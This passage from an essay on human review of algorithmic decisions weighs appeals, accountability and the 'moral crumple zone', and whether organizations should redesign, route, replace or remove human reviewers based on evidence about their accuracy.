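Green doubts that appeals offer much protection, because they begin after a decision has done harm and many people lack the knowledge or means to request one. An organization can measure how many errors appeals correct and how many they miss by getting independent reference answers for the appealed decisions and for a random sample of the rest. If appeals correct 50 errors a year and the sample suggests that another 1,000 went unchallenged, appeals are useful but can't be the main safeguard. The organization could also offer a randomly chosen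 group help with appealing, to find out how many errors persist only because the process is too difficult.

Accountability is a reason for review even when accuracy doesn't change, since people may want someone who can explain a decision and answer for it. But Sterz and colleagues argue that a person can't be responsible for an outcome without the power to change it. Accountability can therefore justify keeping reviewers who don't improve accuracy, but only if they have real influence over decisions, which decorative reviewers lack.

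Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and in a complex automated system, the nearest human may likewise absorb the blame and protect the system's reputation. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the press blamed human error, although the control room was badly designed and managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters. Green reports that after the wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief and the companies behind the facial recognition system blamed the investigators.

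Elish acknowledges that the operators' actions contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island, but she objects to singling them out while overlooking the people who designed and managed the plant. It may be fair to blame a reviewer who ignored a clear warning that they had time to act on.

An organization can find out which description fits by giving the case to several similar reviewers who don't know how it ended, with the same information and time the original reviewer had. If most of them also miss the error, the organization should look at the system and working conditions before punishing anyone. It can also compare who was blamed for past failures with who had the power to prevent them.

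A column in The Straits Times, *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, warns that the illusion of human control can be more dangerous than its obvious absence. One way this could happen is that managers skip other safeguards because they expect a reviewer to catch mistakes. Researchers could test for this by asking managers to plan a system's launch, telling a random half of them that a person will check every output, and comparing how much other testing each group requests.

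### Redesign, route, replace or remove

If a study finds no gain, an organization can redesign the review, send fewer cases to people, replace the review with something else, or remove the reviewers.

Redesign makes most sense when reviewers know something useful but use it badly, or when working conditions stop them from using it. Participants in Faas and colleagues' grading workshops wanted a clear role, to know how the AI reached its decisions, to contribute something meaningful, and to have contact with other reviewers. These changes are plausible improvements, but the workshops didn't test whether they make reviewers more accurate. The Straits Times column cites airline pilots, who learn how automation can fail and sometimes fly by hand to keep up their skills. Green suggests evaluating a rule that every override needs a written reason and a supervisor's approval. That might suit a very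 accurate system because it would discourage harmful overrides, but it would probably discourage corrective ones too.

A more radical redesign would restrict what reviewers can choose. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, that answer takes effect. Otherwise, a person picks from the set. For some tasks, people decided more accurately when they could choose only from the set. But they couldn't choose the right answer if the set omitted it. The method might also be hard to reconcile with Article 14, which says that people must be able to disregard the output. The organization needs to test any new design on fresh cases, because the earlier result no longer applies.

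Routing requires recognizing in advance the cases where people help. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look for groups of cases that an algorithm can't tell apart, check whether people's judgments predict the outcomes within each group, and use the judgments that do to improve the predictions. They found that people could improve predictions in particular cases even when the algorithm was more accurate on average. An organization that tries this will need past cases with both human judgments and reliable outcomes, and new cases to confirm the routing rule. It should also audit the cases that people no longer review.

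Replacement can mean using a different safeguard, such as regular audits, instead of reviewers, or using people instead of the algorithm. Green bases the choice on how much a decision needs human discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is. He would let a trustworthy algorithm make most or all of the decisions where discretion matters little, and have people decide alone where discretion matters a lot and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In the mixed cases, he would leave decisions to people unless research shows that the algorithm helps them. A finding that reviewers add nothing to an algorithm is not a reason to trust the algorithm, since both may be bad at the task.

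Removing reviewers requires the strongest evidence, because nobody will be there to catch errors the study missed. The organization should first show that accuracy wouldn't fall by more than an agreed margin and that reviewers aren't preventing severe failures. It also has to check whether the law allows decisions without human involvement. Even if the law does, the organization still needs a working appeals process, regular audits and a named manager with the authority to switch the system off. It could begin by removing review from a random tenth of low-risk cases and comparing their outcomes with those of the rest.
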